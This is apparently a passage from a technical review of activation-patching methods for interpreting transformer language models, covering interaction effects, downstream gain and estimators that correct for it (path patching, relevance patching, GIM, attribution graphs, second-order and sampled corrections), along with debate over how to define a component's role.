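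The study also describes three heads, L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11, as nearly invisible when patched alone. Yet L4H11 ranks 7th of 144 by noising in the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. So whether single-head patching misses a head depends on the details of the experiment.

Interactions between components also make it hard to predict the effect of ablating several together. On a task in which GPT-2 small must fill in a year later than a given one, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

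Ablating a larger set of heads can even do less damage than ablating only some of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads in the name task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. With the circuit gone, the other 118 heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.07, so ablating them too raised it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024)* had already reported the same reversal for the name and year tasks. An ablation effect is therefore not a share of a fixed total.

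### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the interaction and use it as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. They take this view from epidemiology. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives the example of acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In its simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The path through inflammation is then entirely interaction, and subtracting the interaction would hide how the disease develops.

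The induction heads' effect on the name task is almost all interaction, so a researcher who removed the interaction would conclude that the heads do nothing. Removing it also doesn't remove downstream gain. It replaces the gain on the clean prompt with the gain on the corrupted prompt, which is no more neutral a setting.

Using the signs of the two scores to diagnose a head's role has weaker support. In the first version of their paper, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed that a positive pure indirect effect with a negative interaction indicates a head whose work others can also do, and that a negative effect with a positive interaction indicates a harmful head that others oppose. Their later measurements show several problems with this proposal.

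A positive interaction doesn't always mean amplification. The effect of L10H7 is −1.614 on the corrupted background and −1.249 on the clean one. The interaction is +0.365, but the clean background has made the head's harmful effect smaller.

The interaction alone also doesn't show whether an effect has changed sign. L9H6's effect goes from +1.085 to −0.473, so the same written change favours the right name on one background and the wrong name on the other. No positive gain factor can describe this reversal, yet L9H6's interaction of −1.558 looks like a milder version of L9H9's −2.281.

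Backup heads provide the most direct test, because a backup should matter more once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this by ablating all three name movers together. The table compares the result with the interaction effect for four of the eight heads in the group.

| Head | INT | Change in noising effect after name-mover ablation |
|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | −0.015 |
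| L10H1 | −0.146 | +0.017 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | +0.002 | +0.596 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of the interaction doesn't predict which heads respond to the ablation. L10H10 has the most negative interaction of the eight heads but shows no clear response. L11H2 has almost no interaction, yet its effect changes from −0.359 to about +0.24, the largest response in the group. Of the four heads that behave like name movers in the intact model, three barely respond.

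The interaction and the backup test don't match because they change the background in different ways. The interaction compares two prompts, while the backup test compares a clean run with and without three heads, and a head's gain can depend on one change and not the other. A large interaction is good evidence that an effect size would change on a different background, but further ablations are needed to find which part of the background is responsible. A small interaction is no assurance that the effect size would stay the same on backgrounds the experiment didn't include.

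Averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs was larger than the magnitude of its mean. L9H9 is one of the exceptions, but its noising effect is much less stable. The reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, twice the mean of 0.294, so corrupting the head probably raises the logit difference on many prompts.

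## Tests of estimators that correct for gain

Gain differs between layers, positions and prompts, so multiplying all effect sizes by one constant can't correct for it. Researchers have developed several methods that are more complex, but most leave some or all of the gain in the result.

| Method | What it estimates | Downstream gain |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | The effect along one chosen route | Stays in, for that route |
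| Fixed multipliers | The effect in a simplified network with some scaling factors held constant | Keeps its current value but can't respond to the intervention |
| Second-order and sampled corrections | The ordinary patching effect, more accurately | Stays in |
| Division by gain | The size of the written change times its cosine with the gradient | Divided out |

### Path patching

Path patching measures a component's effect along one route at a time, so researchers can use it to tell whether a later component carries a signal, amplifies it or partly cancels it.

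Suppose that component A writes to the residual stream, a later component B reads from it, and C is the output, measured as a logit difference. A noising experiment could then go as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. For the direct route from A to C, take the final residual stream of the clean run and replace A's output with its corrupted version. Leave B's clean output in place and compute the logit difference.
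3. For the route through B, compute B's output from a stream in which only A's contribution is corrupted. Then run the clean prompt with this output in place of B's usual one, while everything else receives A's clean output.

The table shows how much the logit difference falls in three versions of this network.

| What B does | Direct route | Route through B | Ordinary patching of A |
|---|---|---|---|
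| Carries the signal | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Amplifies the signal | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cancels part of the signal | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Ordinary patching gives 2.5 in all three cases, while path patching distinguishes them. The effects along the two routes add up to the total here because the example is linear, but they may not in a real model, where the final normalization depends on the changes in A and B together.

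Comparing direct routes removes differences in gain between layers, at least to first order, for components that write at the last position on the same prompt. But it gives a score of zero to components that act only through other components, such as the induction heads in the name task.

The route through B still includes the gain of B and of everything after it. In the second row, B might write 1.5 units itself, or write 0.3 units that a later layer multiplies by five. Further path patches could separate these cases, but the number of routes grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads to patch individually, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with large parts of the model and using path patching last.

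Noising and denoising can also require different sets of routes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising two routes, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores the answer. An experimenter who instead corrupts every route the circuit doesn't need must leave three clean, those two and the route from the head to the neuron.

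### Relevance patching

The gradient in attribution patching accounts for changes in multipliers that the model computes from the residual stream, such as normalization scales and attention weights. A researcher can treat some of these multipliers as constants during the backward pass. For RMSNorm, treating the scale *s* as constant leaves a derivative of 1/*s* (times the learned weights) and drops the term for the change in *s*.

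Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced a version called relevance patching. It replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient ρ:

$$\Delta m \;\approx\; (a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{original}})\cdot\rho$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. In their experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues held the normalization scales and part of each MLP activation function constant. They also described a rule for holding attention weights constant but did not use it.

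Relevance patching's rule for activation functions can give very different results from the gradient. GPT-2 uses GELU, *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. At *x* = −1, the output is −0.159 and the slope is −0.083. If a patch moves *x* to 0, the output rises by 0.159, but the slope predicts a fall of 0.083. The rule holds Φ(−1) = 0.159 constant and predicts the rise exactly. It is exact for any patch to zero but approximate for patches to other values.

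Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task with the two names swapped. They measured the correlation between each method's estimates and exact patching effects in eight models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Patched activation | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 small | Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
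| GPT-2 small | MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | Residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B | MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. Relevance patching was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

The comparison doesn't test the rules separately, but the rule for activation functions may matter more than the rule for normalization, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small didn't make attribution patching more accurate. The correlations also don't show whether the estimates are the right size, because estimates that were all half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

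Relevance patching doesn't remove gain. If the scale is 4, a later layer still receives a quarter of the written change, and the coefficient still includes every later multiplication. The method succeeds when it reproduces the ordinary patching effect, including any amplification.

### Gradients for joint effects

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) also held the normalization scale constant in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, but their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together.

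It addresses a form of self-repair within attention. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each and copies the same value, 1, from both. If an experimenter removes one token's attention score, the softmax shifts its weight to the other token, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores changes the output. With $s_j$ for the attention weight on token *j* and $g_j$ for the rate at which the output changes with that weight, the gradient for the underlying score $a_j$ is

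$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k(g_j-g_k)$$

The gradient with respect to the attention scores is zero when all the tokens with nonzero weight have the same $g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to a token's attention weight. GIM therefore flattens the attention weights during the backward pass by recomputing the softmax at a temperature of 2. For example, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. This gives the third token more influence on the gradient if its value differs from the others.

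GIM also halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4*x* and a key is 5*x*, their product at *x* = 3 is 180. Setting *x* to zero removes 180, but multiplying the gradient by the change in *x* gives 360, because this counts the full product once through the query and once through the key. Halving corrects the estimate in this example, but Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is too coarse when a component affects mainly the query or mainly the key.

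In a benchmark of circuits in four language models, one score measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13 on this score, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching of connections and 1.56 for the best version that averages gradients along a path. On a second score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, GIM scored about the same as that path-based method. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on the first score may come from separating helpful and harmful connections better.

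The benchmark scores circuits and doesn't measure how closely an estimator matches the exact effects of patching individual components. Results for exact patching of connections were available for three model and task combinations, and GIM found better-scoring circuits than exact patching on two of them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared GIM's estimates with the exact effects of patching individual components, and GIM did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In GPT-2 on the name task, GIM's error on the five components with the largest effects was 54.7% of the range of true effects, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching.

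These results are compatible because two interchangeable parts can have a large joint effect even when neither has an effect alone. Edin and colleagues note that the better target depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes an intervention always changes all the interacting attention scores. When GIM is used to measure one component's own contribution, the result still depends on the rest of the model, but in a different way.

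### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) held normalization scales and attention weights constant in *Circuit Tracing*. Their method builds an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that replaces the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

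The edge from a source feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from *s* to *t* that go through residual connections and attention heads but not through other features. The formula therefore separates how active a feature is from how strongly the frozen network passes its output to the next feature. Within this simplified network, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

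To compare the graphs with the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and measured the changes in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the stronger influences, but not that they estimate the sizes of those influences accurately.

Other tests suggest the sizes are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the simplified one, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the disturbances in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the disturbance's length became much less accurate than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the missing normalization is responsible, since a fixed divisor doesn't adjust when the stream gets longer.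 Errors in the transcoder could also contribute.

The cross-layer transcoder can also count amplification by later MLPs as part of an early feature's own output. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers, which makes the graph easier to read.

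Freezing attention leaves out effects that depend on changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Their graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. In the name task, such a graph would omit much of the influence of S-inhibition heads, which mainly change where the name movers attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

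### More accurate estimates of patching

*When Attribution Patching Lies* keeps the ordinary gradient and adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta m\;\approx\; g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here *H* is the Hessian of the output measure with respect to the component's activation. A second backward pass can compute *H*δ directly, so the method never builds the full matrix.

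For example, suppose the output is *a* + ½*a*² and a patch raises *a* from 0 to 2. The gradient at the start is 1, so attribution patching predicts a change of 2. The second-order term adds another 2 because the network responds more strongly as *a* increases, and this gives the exact effect of 4. For a researcher who wants to measure only how much the component wrote, the corrected estimate is less accurate.

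For large patches, the method can divide the change into several steps and recompute both terms at each step. In theory, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. The table gives errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
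|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction step overshot and more than doubled the error, but five steps reduced it below its original level. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the error was still nearly half of the range after five steps.

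The second-order term also helps researchers decide which estimates to check. *When Attribution Patching Lies* divides its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}$$

In the example above, this reliability score is 1, meaning that the missing term is as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

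The correction can change which components enter a circuit. The layer-4 head that attribution patching had ranked too low for the name-task circuit had a reliability score of 1.32. The correction raised it to 12th, high enough to be included.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for others. Their method, Guided-AP, first measures a small sample that includes components with both large and small estimated effects. It then adds the sample's median error to every estimate that remains unmeasured:

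$$\hat\Delta_i=\begin{cases}\Delta_i & \text{if component } i \text{ was measured}\\ g_i+c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $\Delta_i$ is the exact effect, $g_i$ is the attribution patching estimate, and *c* is the median error. If five sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the method adds 0.2 to the estimates for all unmeasured components. It uses the rest of its budget for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

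Zhang and colleagues used Guided-AP with 256 exact measurements per layer to estimate the effects of MLP neurons. Across three tasks, its average error was 17 to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B and 14 to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B than that of a baseline that used the same running time to patch the largest estimates exactly, without correcting the rest. The sample had to be representative, since the error rose in eight of nine settings when they instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates.

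Guided-AP adds the same number to its estimate of every unmeasured effect. This doesn't change the order of those estimates, so the method can improve accuracy without changing which components rank highest. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP and the baseline both found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned an average correction for individual heads from earlier prompts and applied it to new ones. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models. But it increased the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

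Neither the second-order correction nor Guided-AP removes gain, because both are designed to reproduce the results of exact patching, which include gain. In the earlier toy example, a perfect estimate of patching would still rank component A above component B, although B wrote four times as much as A.

### Dividing an effect by its gain

The simplest way to remove gain is to divide the effect by the length of the gradient at the point where the component writes:

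$$\frac{\Delta m}{\|g\|}\;\approx\;\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

Dividing by the gain leaves the size of the written change times its cosine with the gradient. In the toy example, A's score becomes 1 and B's becomes 4, which match the amounts they wrote because both changes point along the gradient. This division lets us compare components with different written changes, whereas experiments with equal-length interventions hold ‖δ‖ fixed and let gain vary.

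The score still depends on later layers after it is divided by gain, because those layers determine the direction of the gradient. If a component writes 4 units perpendicular to the gradient, its score is zero. The score therefore measures how much a component writes along the gradient, the direction that most affects the chosen output, not how much it writes in total.

Components that write at the same layer and position on the same prompt share a gradient, so dividing their effects by its length doesn't change their ranking. The division matters when researchers compare layers or positions, or average over prompts. In the earlier example of two heads with average effects of 3 and 5, dividing on each prompt before averaging gives both a score of 2, the average amount each wrote. Dividing the averages by the mean gain of 2 gives 1.5 and 2.5, so the distortion remains.

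#### When gain is close to zero

The division can also produce enormous scores. Suppose a third component, D, writes 0.5 units to a head that already places nearly all its attention on another token. The gradient at the start is only 0.01, but the full patch redirects the head's attention and changes the output by 0.3. Adding a small constant to the gain limits the resulting score:

| Component | Amount written | Effect | Gain | Effect ÷ gain | Effect ÷ (gain + 0.1) |
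|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.64 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 2.73 |

Simple division puts D first, with a score 60 times the amount it wrote. Adding 0.1 puts D second, but adding 0.01 would give it a score of 15 and put it first again, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary constant.

This problem arises because the numerator measures a full patch, while the denominator describes a very small one. If both use the first-order estimate, the score can't exceed the amount written, since |*g*·δ| is at most ‖*g*‖‖δ‖, but it would miss the effect of redirecting attention. Dividing the exact effect by the length of the gradient averaged along the patch also keeps the score from exceeding the amount written. However, each component needs its own average, so components at the same layer and position no longer share a divisor.

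Other ratio scores have similar problems with small denominators. Okamoto and Sarti divided effects by the difference in a classifier's output between two dialogues. They excluded the 20.1% of layer and turn combinations where that difference was below 0.05. A score divided by gain might need a similar cutoff, although their divisor measures the difference between the dialogues rather than gain.

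#### Random changes as the divisor

Instead of the gradient, researchers could use the typical effect of random changes at the same point. Since random effects cancel in a simple average, the divisor should be their root mean square. For random changes of length ℓ in a stream with *d* dimensions, the score is

$$\frac{\Delta m}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[(\Delta m_{\text{random}})^2]}}\;\approx\;\sqrt d\;\frac{\|\delta\|}{\ell}\cos\theta$$

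To first order, if ℓ is the same everywhere, this gives the same ranking as dividing by the length of the gradient. If ℓ instead matches the length of each component's written change, the size cancels and only √*d* cos θ remains. In the toy example, A and B would tie even though B wrote four times as much. This version tests whether a component writes in a more effective direction than a random vector of the same length, but it doesn't measure how much the component wrote.

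Random changes measure the response to a change of realistic size, but they require many extra runs and may push the model into unusual states. If the changes are especially disruptive at one layer, the divisor for that layer will be too large and its components will receive low scores.

A search of preprints from the past year found no test of a score that divides a transformer component's effect by the length of the gradient. The search did not cover the version of the score that uses random changes. One simple test would be to strengthen a later layer's response to a component without changing what the component writes. A good correction should remove most of the resulting increase in effect size, although the gradient's direction could also change.

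### A failed test outside transformers' internal components

The closest published test concerns a score that combines representations of text, video and audio. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perturbation Magnitude*, studied how this score changes when a video is blurred or its sound becomes noisy. A model represents each of the three as a vector of length 1. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the cosines between the three pairs of vectors, the score is

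$$V=\sqrt{1+2xyz-x^2-y^2-z^2}$$

This is the volume of the box-like shape that the three vectors span. It is zero when the vectors are identical and 1 when they are all perpendicular. Luo and colleagues split a change in the score into the same three factors as before: the local gain $g_V$ (the length of the score's gradient with respect to the cosines), the size of the change in the cosines, and its direction relative to the gradient. They then tried to correct the score by dividing it by its gain:

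$$\tilde V=\frac{V}{g_V+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=0.1\times\operatorname{median}(g_V)$$

The first of two requirements set before the test was that the size of the change in the cosines should predict the score's response better after that response was divided by gain. The requirement was a clear improvement in at least three of four cases, but only two improved clearly.

| Data and disturbance | Change in share of variance explained |
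|---|---|
| MSR-VTT, blurred video | +0.069 |
| DiDeMo, blurred video | +0.104 |
| MSR-VTT, noisy audio | −0.013 |
| DiDeMo, noisy audio | −0.085 |

The third result was not distinguishable from zero, and the last was clearly negative. The second requirement was that the corrected score keep the same best match for at least 98% of searches with undisturbed videos. It did so for 97.5% on MSR-VTT and 94.6% on DiDeMo, so the correction failed this requirement too.

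The second failure has little bearing on component rankings. A search system should keep its good matches after a correction, but correcting component scores for gain should change their ranking if gain has distorted it. The method also divided the score by gain, while a correction for patching would divide the change caused by an intervention. Even the first requirement concerns a function of three cosines, which is far simpler than the later layers of a transformer.

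When Luo and colleagues compared pairs of samples with changes of nearly equal size, multiplying gain by size correctly predicted which response was larger only 50 to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. Including direction raised this to between 84 and 99%. Dividing by gain doesn't remove differences in direction, so the responses still don't depend on size alone. The same is true of transformer components, because the cosine remains after the division.

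## Whether effect size shows what a component does

Dividing an effect by its downstream gain corrects the measurement only if we define a component's role to exclude that gain.

### Two views of a component's role

On the *output view*, a component's role is what it computes and writes to the residual stream. Suppose further training doubles a later layer's response to a head without changing the head's weights or inputs. The head's effect size grows, but it still attends to the same tokens and writes the same vector, so it seems odd to say that its role has changed. Including gain in a component's role also counts the same amplification twice. If a head writes 1 unit and a later MLP adds 1.5 in response, ablating the head removes 2.5 units and ablating the MLP removes 1.5. These effects add up to 4, although the two components together write only 2.5.

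On the *whole-model view*, a component's role includes how later layers use its output. In the name task, a duplicate token head's output doesn't promote any name by itself. It is a signal of repetition only because later heads use it as one.

The length of a written vector is also partly arbitrary. Suppose only one later head reads a certain direction. If we halve what a component writes in that direction and double the later head's weights for it, the model's outputs stay the same, apart from small changes in normalization scales. The component's effect size also stays the same, but its "own contribution" halves.

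The philosophy of science offers some support for the whole-model view. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) distinguishes the structural features of a mechanism's parts, such as size and shape, from their functional roles, which include their causal powers and overall contribution to the mechanism. By this distinction, how later layers use a component's output is relevant to the component's role, but the distinction doesn't determine how to divide the credit for an amplified signal.

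Direct effects exclude amplification, but *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) points out that they also miss components that act through other components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that direct scores are also biased toward late layers. In the model it examined, the later half of the layers got about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%.

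### The same change in different contexts

If gain is part of a component's role, that role can change with the prompt. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tests this with prompts that list the arrows in a small graph. The list stays the same while the instruction changes from checking for the path A→B→C to checking for the direct arrow A→C.

The researchers shifted a head's output by a fixed amount along a fixed direction and measured the responses of later components. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The same switch reduced its influence on a later point in the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346, so no single gain factor describes both changes.

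In another test, the model had to say whether two arrows were both present. The researchers changed a head's output in the way it would normally change if one of the arrows appeared. That arrow's appearance would change the correct answer only if the other arrow was already present. A later head's mean squared response was larger when the other arrow was present than when it was absent, by a factor of 1.40 in a fine-tuned Gemma model and 1.53 in a fine-tuned Qwen model. The root-mean-square response was therefore only about 18% larger in Gemma and 24% larger in Qwen.

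A head's output can also depend on context. Mohapatra and Bassett edited an early activation so that Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered about the second fact in a list, although the instruction still specified the first. Two later heads then responded mainly to the second fact. Removing gain would therefore not give these heads one fixed role, because the edit also changed which fact they responded to.

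A component's function can also stay the same while its effect on the output varies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual learned features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts. Removing a given feature always subtracts a vector in the same direction, and the vector's length depends on how active the feature is. But the resulting changes in the logits rarely had a common direction across contexts. The directions varied especially widely for features associated with operations such as copying a word from the prompt.

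These features still mattered in one task, where the prompt assigned labels to groups of trigger words and the model had to give the right label. Ablating nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active sets of features left it at 93.6% on average. If a feature helps to copy whatever label the prompt supplies, we would expect removing it to affect different words on different prompts. Its average effect on any one word could then be small even though the model depends on it.

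### Two features for "green"

In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (May 2026) tested whether a feature's connections to later features help predict its effects. They compared two features, A and B, that are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to the word "green" in similar contexts, directly promote green-related words, and come from similar middle layers. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A left it unchanged.

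For each feature, the researchers listed the later features it connects to most strongly, weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together. Feature A connects mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as #6dbe5b. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". Feature A's connections suggested that it would matter on a different prompt. When the researchers asked the model for the hexadecimal value of green and suppressed feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

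They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. The score was

$$\frac{\text{predicted rank}-1}{\text{number of candidates}-1}$$

for the correct feature, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

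| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Activating text and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding downstream features improved the score by 0.076, compared with 0.011 for adding the directly promoted words. In a group of five, a gain of 0.076 is less than a third of one place in the ranking. The researchers repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, but there were still only ten groups, so a few groups could account for much of the difference.

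The result partly supports the whole-model view, because information about later features helped to predict a feature's effects. But the downstream lists helped by identifying what the features connect to, which a single gain factor cannot do. A supporter of the output view could also argue that the lists show what the features already represented, and that feature A already represented green as a colour code.

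*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to the feature's effects. One feature responded strongly to words such as "primary". Strengthening it did not steer the model towards a meaningful continuation, and at high strength the model repeated "school".

### Predicting an edit from ordinary activations

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved more generally that a score calculated only from natural activations and outputs can't always determine the effect of an edit in a direction that natural prompts never vary. Two models could respond identically to all the activations those prompts produce but differently to the edit. The gradient provides the missing information, at least for small edits.

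They tested this on features from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For ablations with a nonzero effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases. Linear probes, which predict the output from a feature's natural activity, did so in only 17 to 35%. This may be partly because the feature was sometimes active only at earlier tokens. In those cases, a probe that uses only the last token predicts no change from the ablation.

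One of their examples shows why the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by an activation-based score barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as long. The researchers chose this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

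### Heads that pass three tests but fail a fourth

A large effect could also lead researchers to assign a head a more specific role than the evidence supports. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four claims about a head:

- Ablating it harms the behaviour.
- A simple classifier can read task information from its activation.
- Restoring its original activation repairs the damage.
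- Its activation can carry the computation into another prompt.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke ablated five heads that mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. This reduced the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on those problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's activation throughout the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from ablating that head.

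Quirke then copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The activation had therefore changed the output broadly without specifically transferring addition.

Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads, across three models, that passed the other three tests, but none clearly transferred its computation. The experiments covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type. The results also don't show that the heads lack the computation, because the target prompt still contains its own instruction, which other heads may pass on.

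In a control experiment, adding a vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify what to do, but left it at zero when the prompt gave the opposite instruction. Failed transfer can therefore mean either that the vector lacks the computation or that the rest of the model doesn't use the vector in the new context.

### Contribution and causal effect

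A component can also contribute a lot to the output without being specific to the task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) calculates contributions from a single unmodified run. The method starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit and works backward, dividing the credit among the earlier components that supplied each input. It holds attention weights, neuron activations and normalization scales fixed at their values from that run.

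On the name task in GPT-2 small, some components in the first layer received high credit, although earlier path-patching experiments had not placed them in the relevant parts of the circuit. To find out why, the researchers compared how often each component appeared among the sources feeding the later heads on ordinary prompts and on matching prompts where no name repeats.

Components that path patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name repeated. First-layer components appeared about as often with or without a repeated name. They behaved like a bias term, which adds the same amount whatever the prompt.

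The test's results are less clear in layers 7 and 8, where the known circuit components fell by only about 15 points. Other components fell by as much as 19 points in some layers, so a small drop doesn't identify a circuit component. The test also needs a matching prompt without the task, which isn't always available.

#### Sensitivity to content and to deletion

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, made a similar distinction by intervening on components. They introduced Interchange-Sobol sensitivity, which compares replacing a component's output with its output from another prompt and replacing it with zero. If *Y* is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, their score is

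$$\delta=\frac{\mathbb E[(Y-Y_{\text{swap}})^2]-\mathbb E[(Y-Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

A positive score means that the wrong content does more damage than no content.

Suppose the output is linear in a component's contribution, which has mean *m* and variance *v* across prompts. If the swapped prompts are independent, swapping gives an average squared change of 2*v*, while zeroing gives *v* + *m*². The score's numerator is the difference, *v* − *m*². A bias-like component contributes the same amount on every prompt, so *v* is zero and the score is negative.

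On factual prompts in GPT-2 small, the first-layer MLP had the highest score of the 24 attention and MLP layers. Three standard methods (direct logit attribution, zero ablation and a version of attribution patching) ranked it between 9th and 13th. In one test, inserting the MLP's output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" into the model's run on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first to 95th place.

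Across prompts, swapping this MLP's output had 2.31 times the squared effect of zeroing it. A linear model doesn't fully describe this result, because the ratio can't exceed 2 in that model. But even in a linear model, a ratio as high as 2 can occur without any special response to wrong content.

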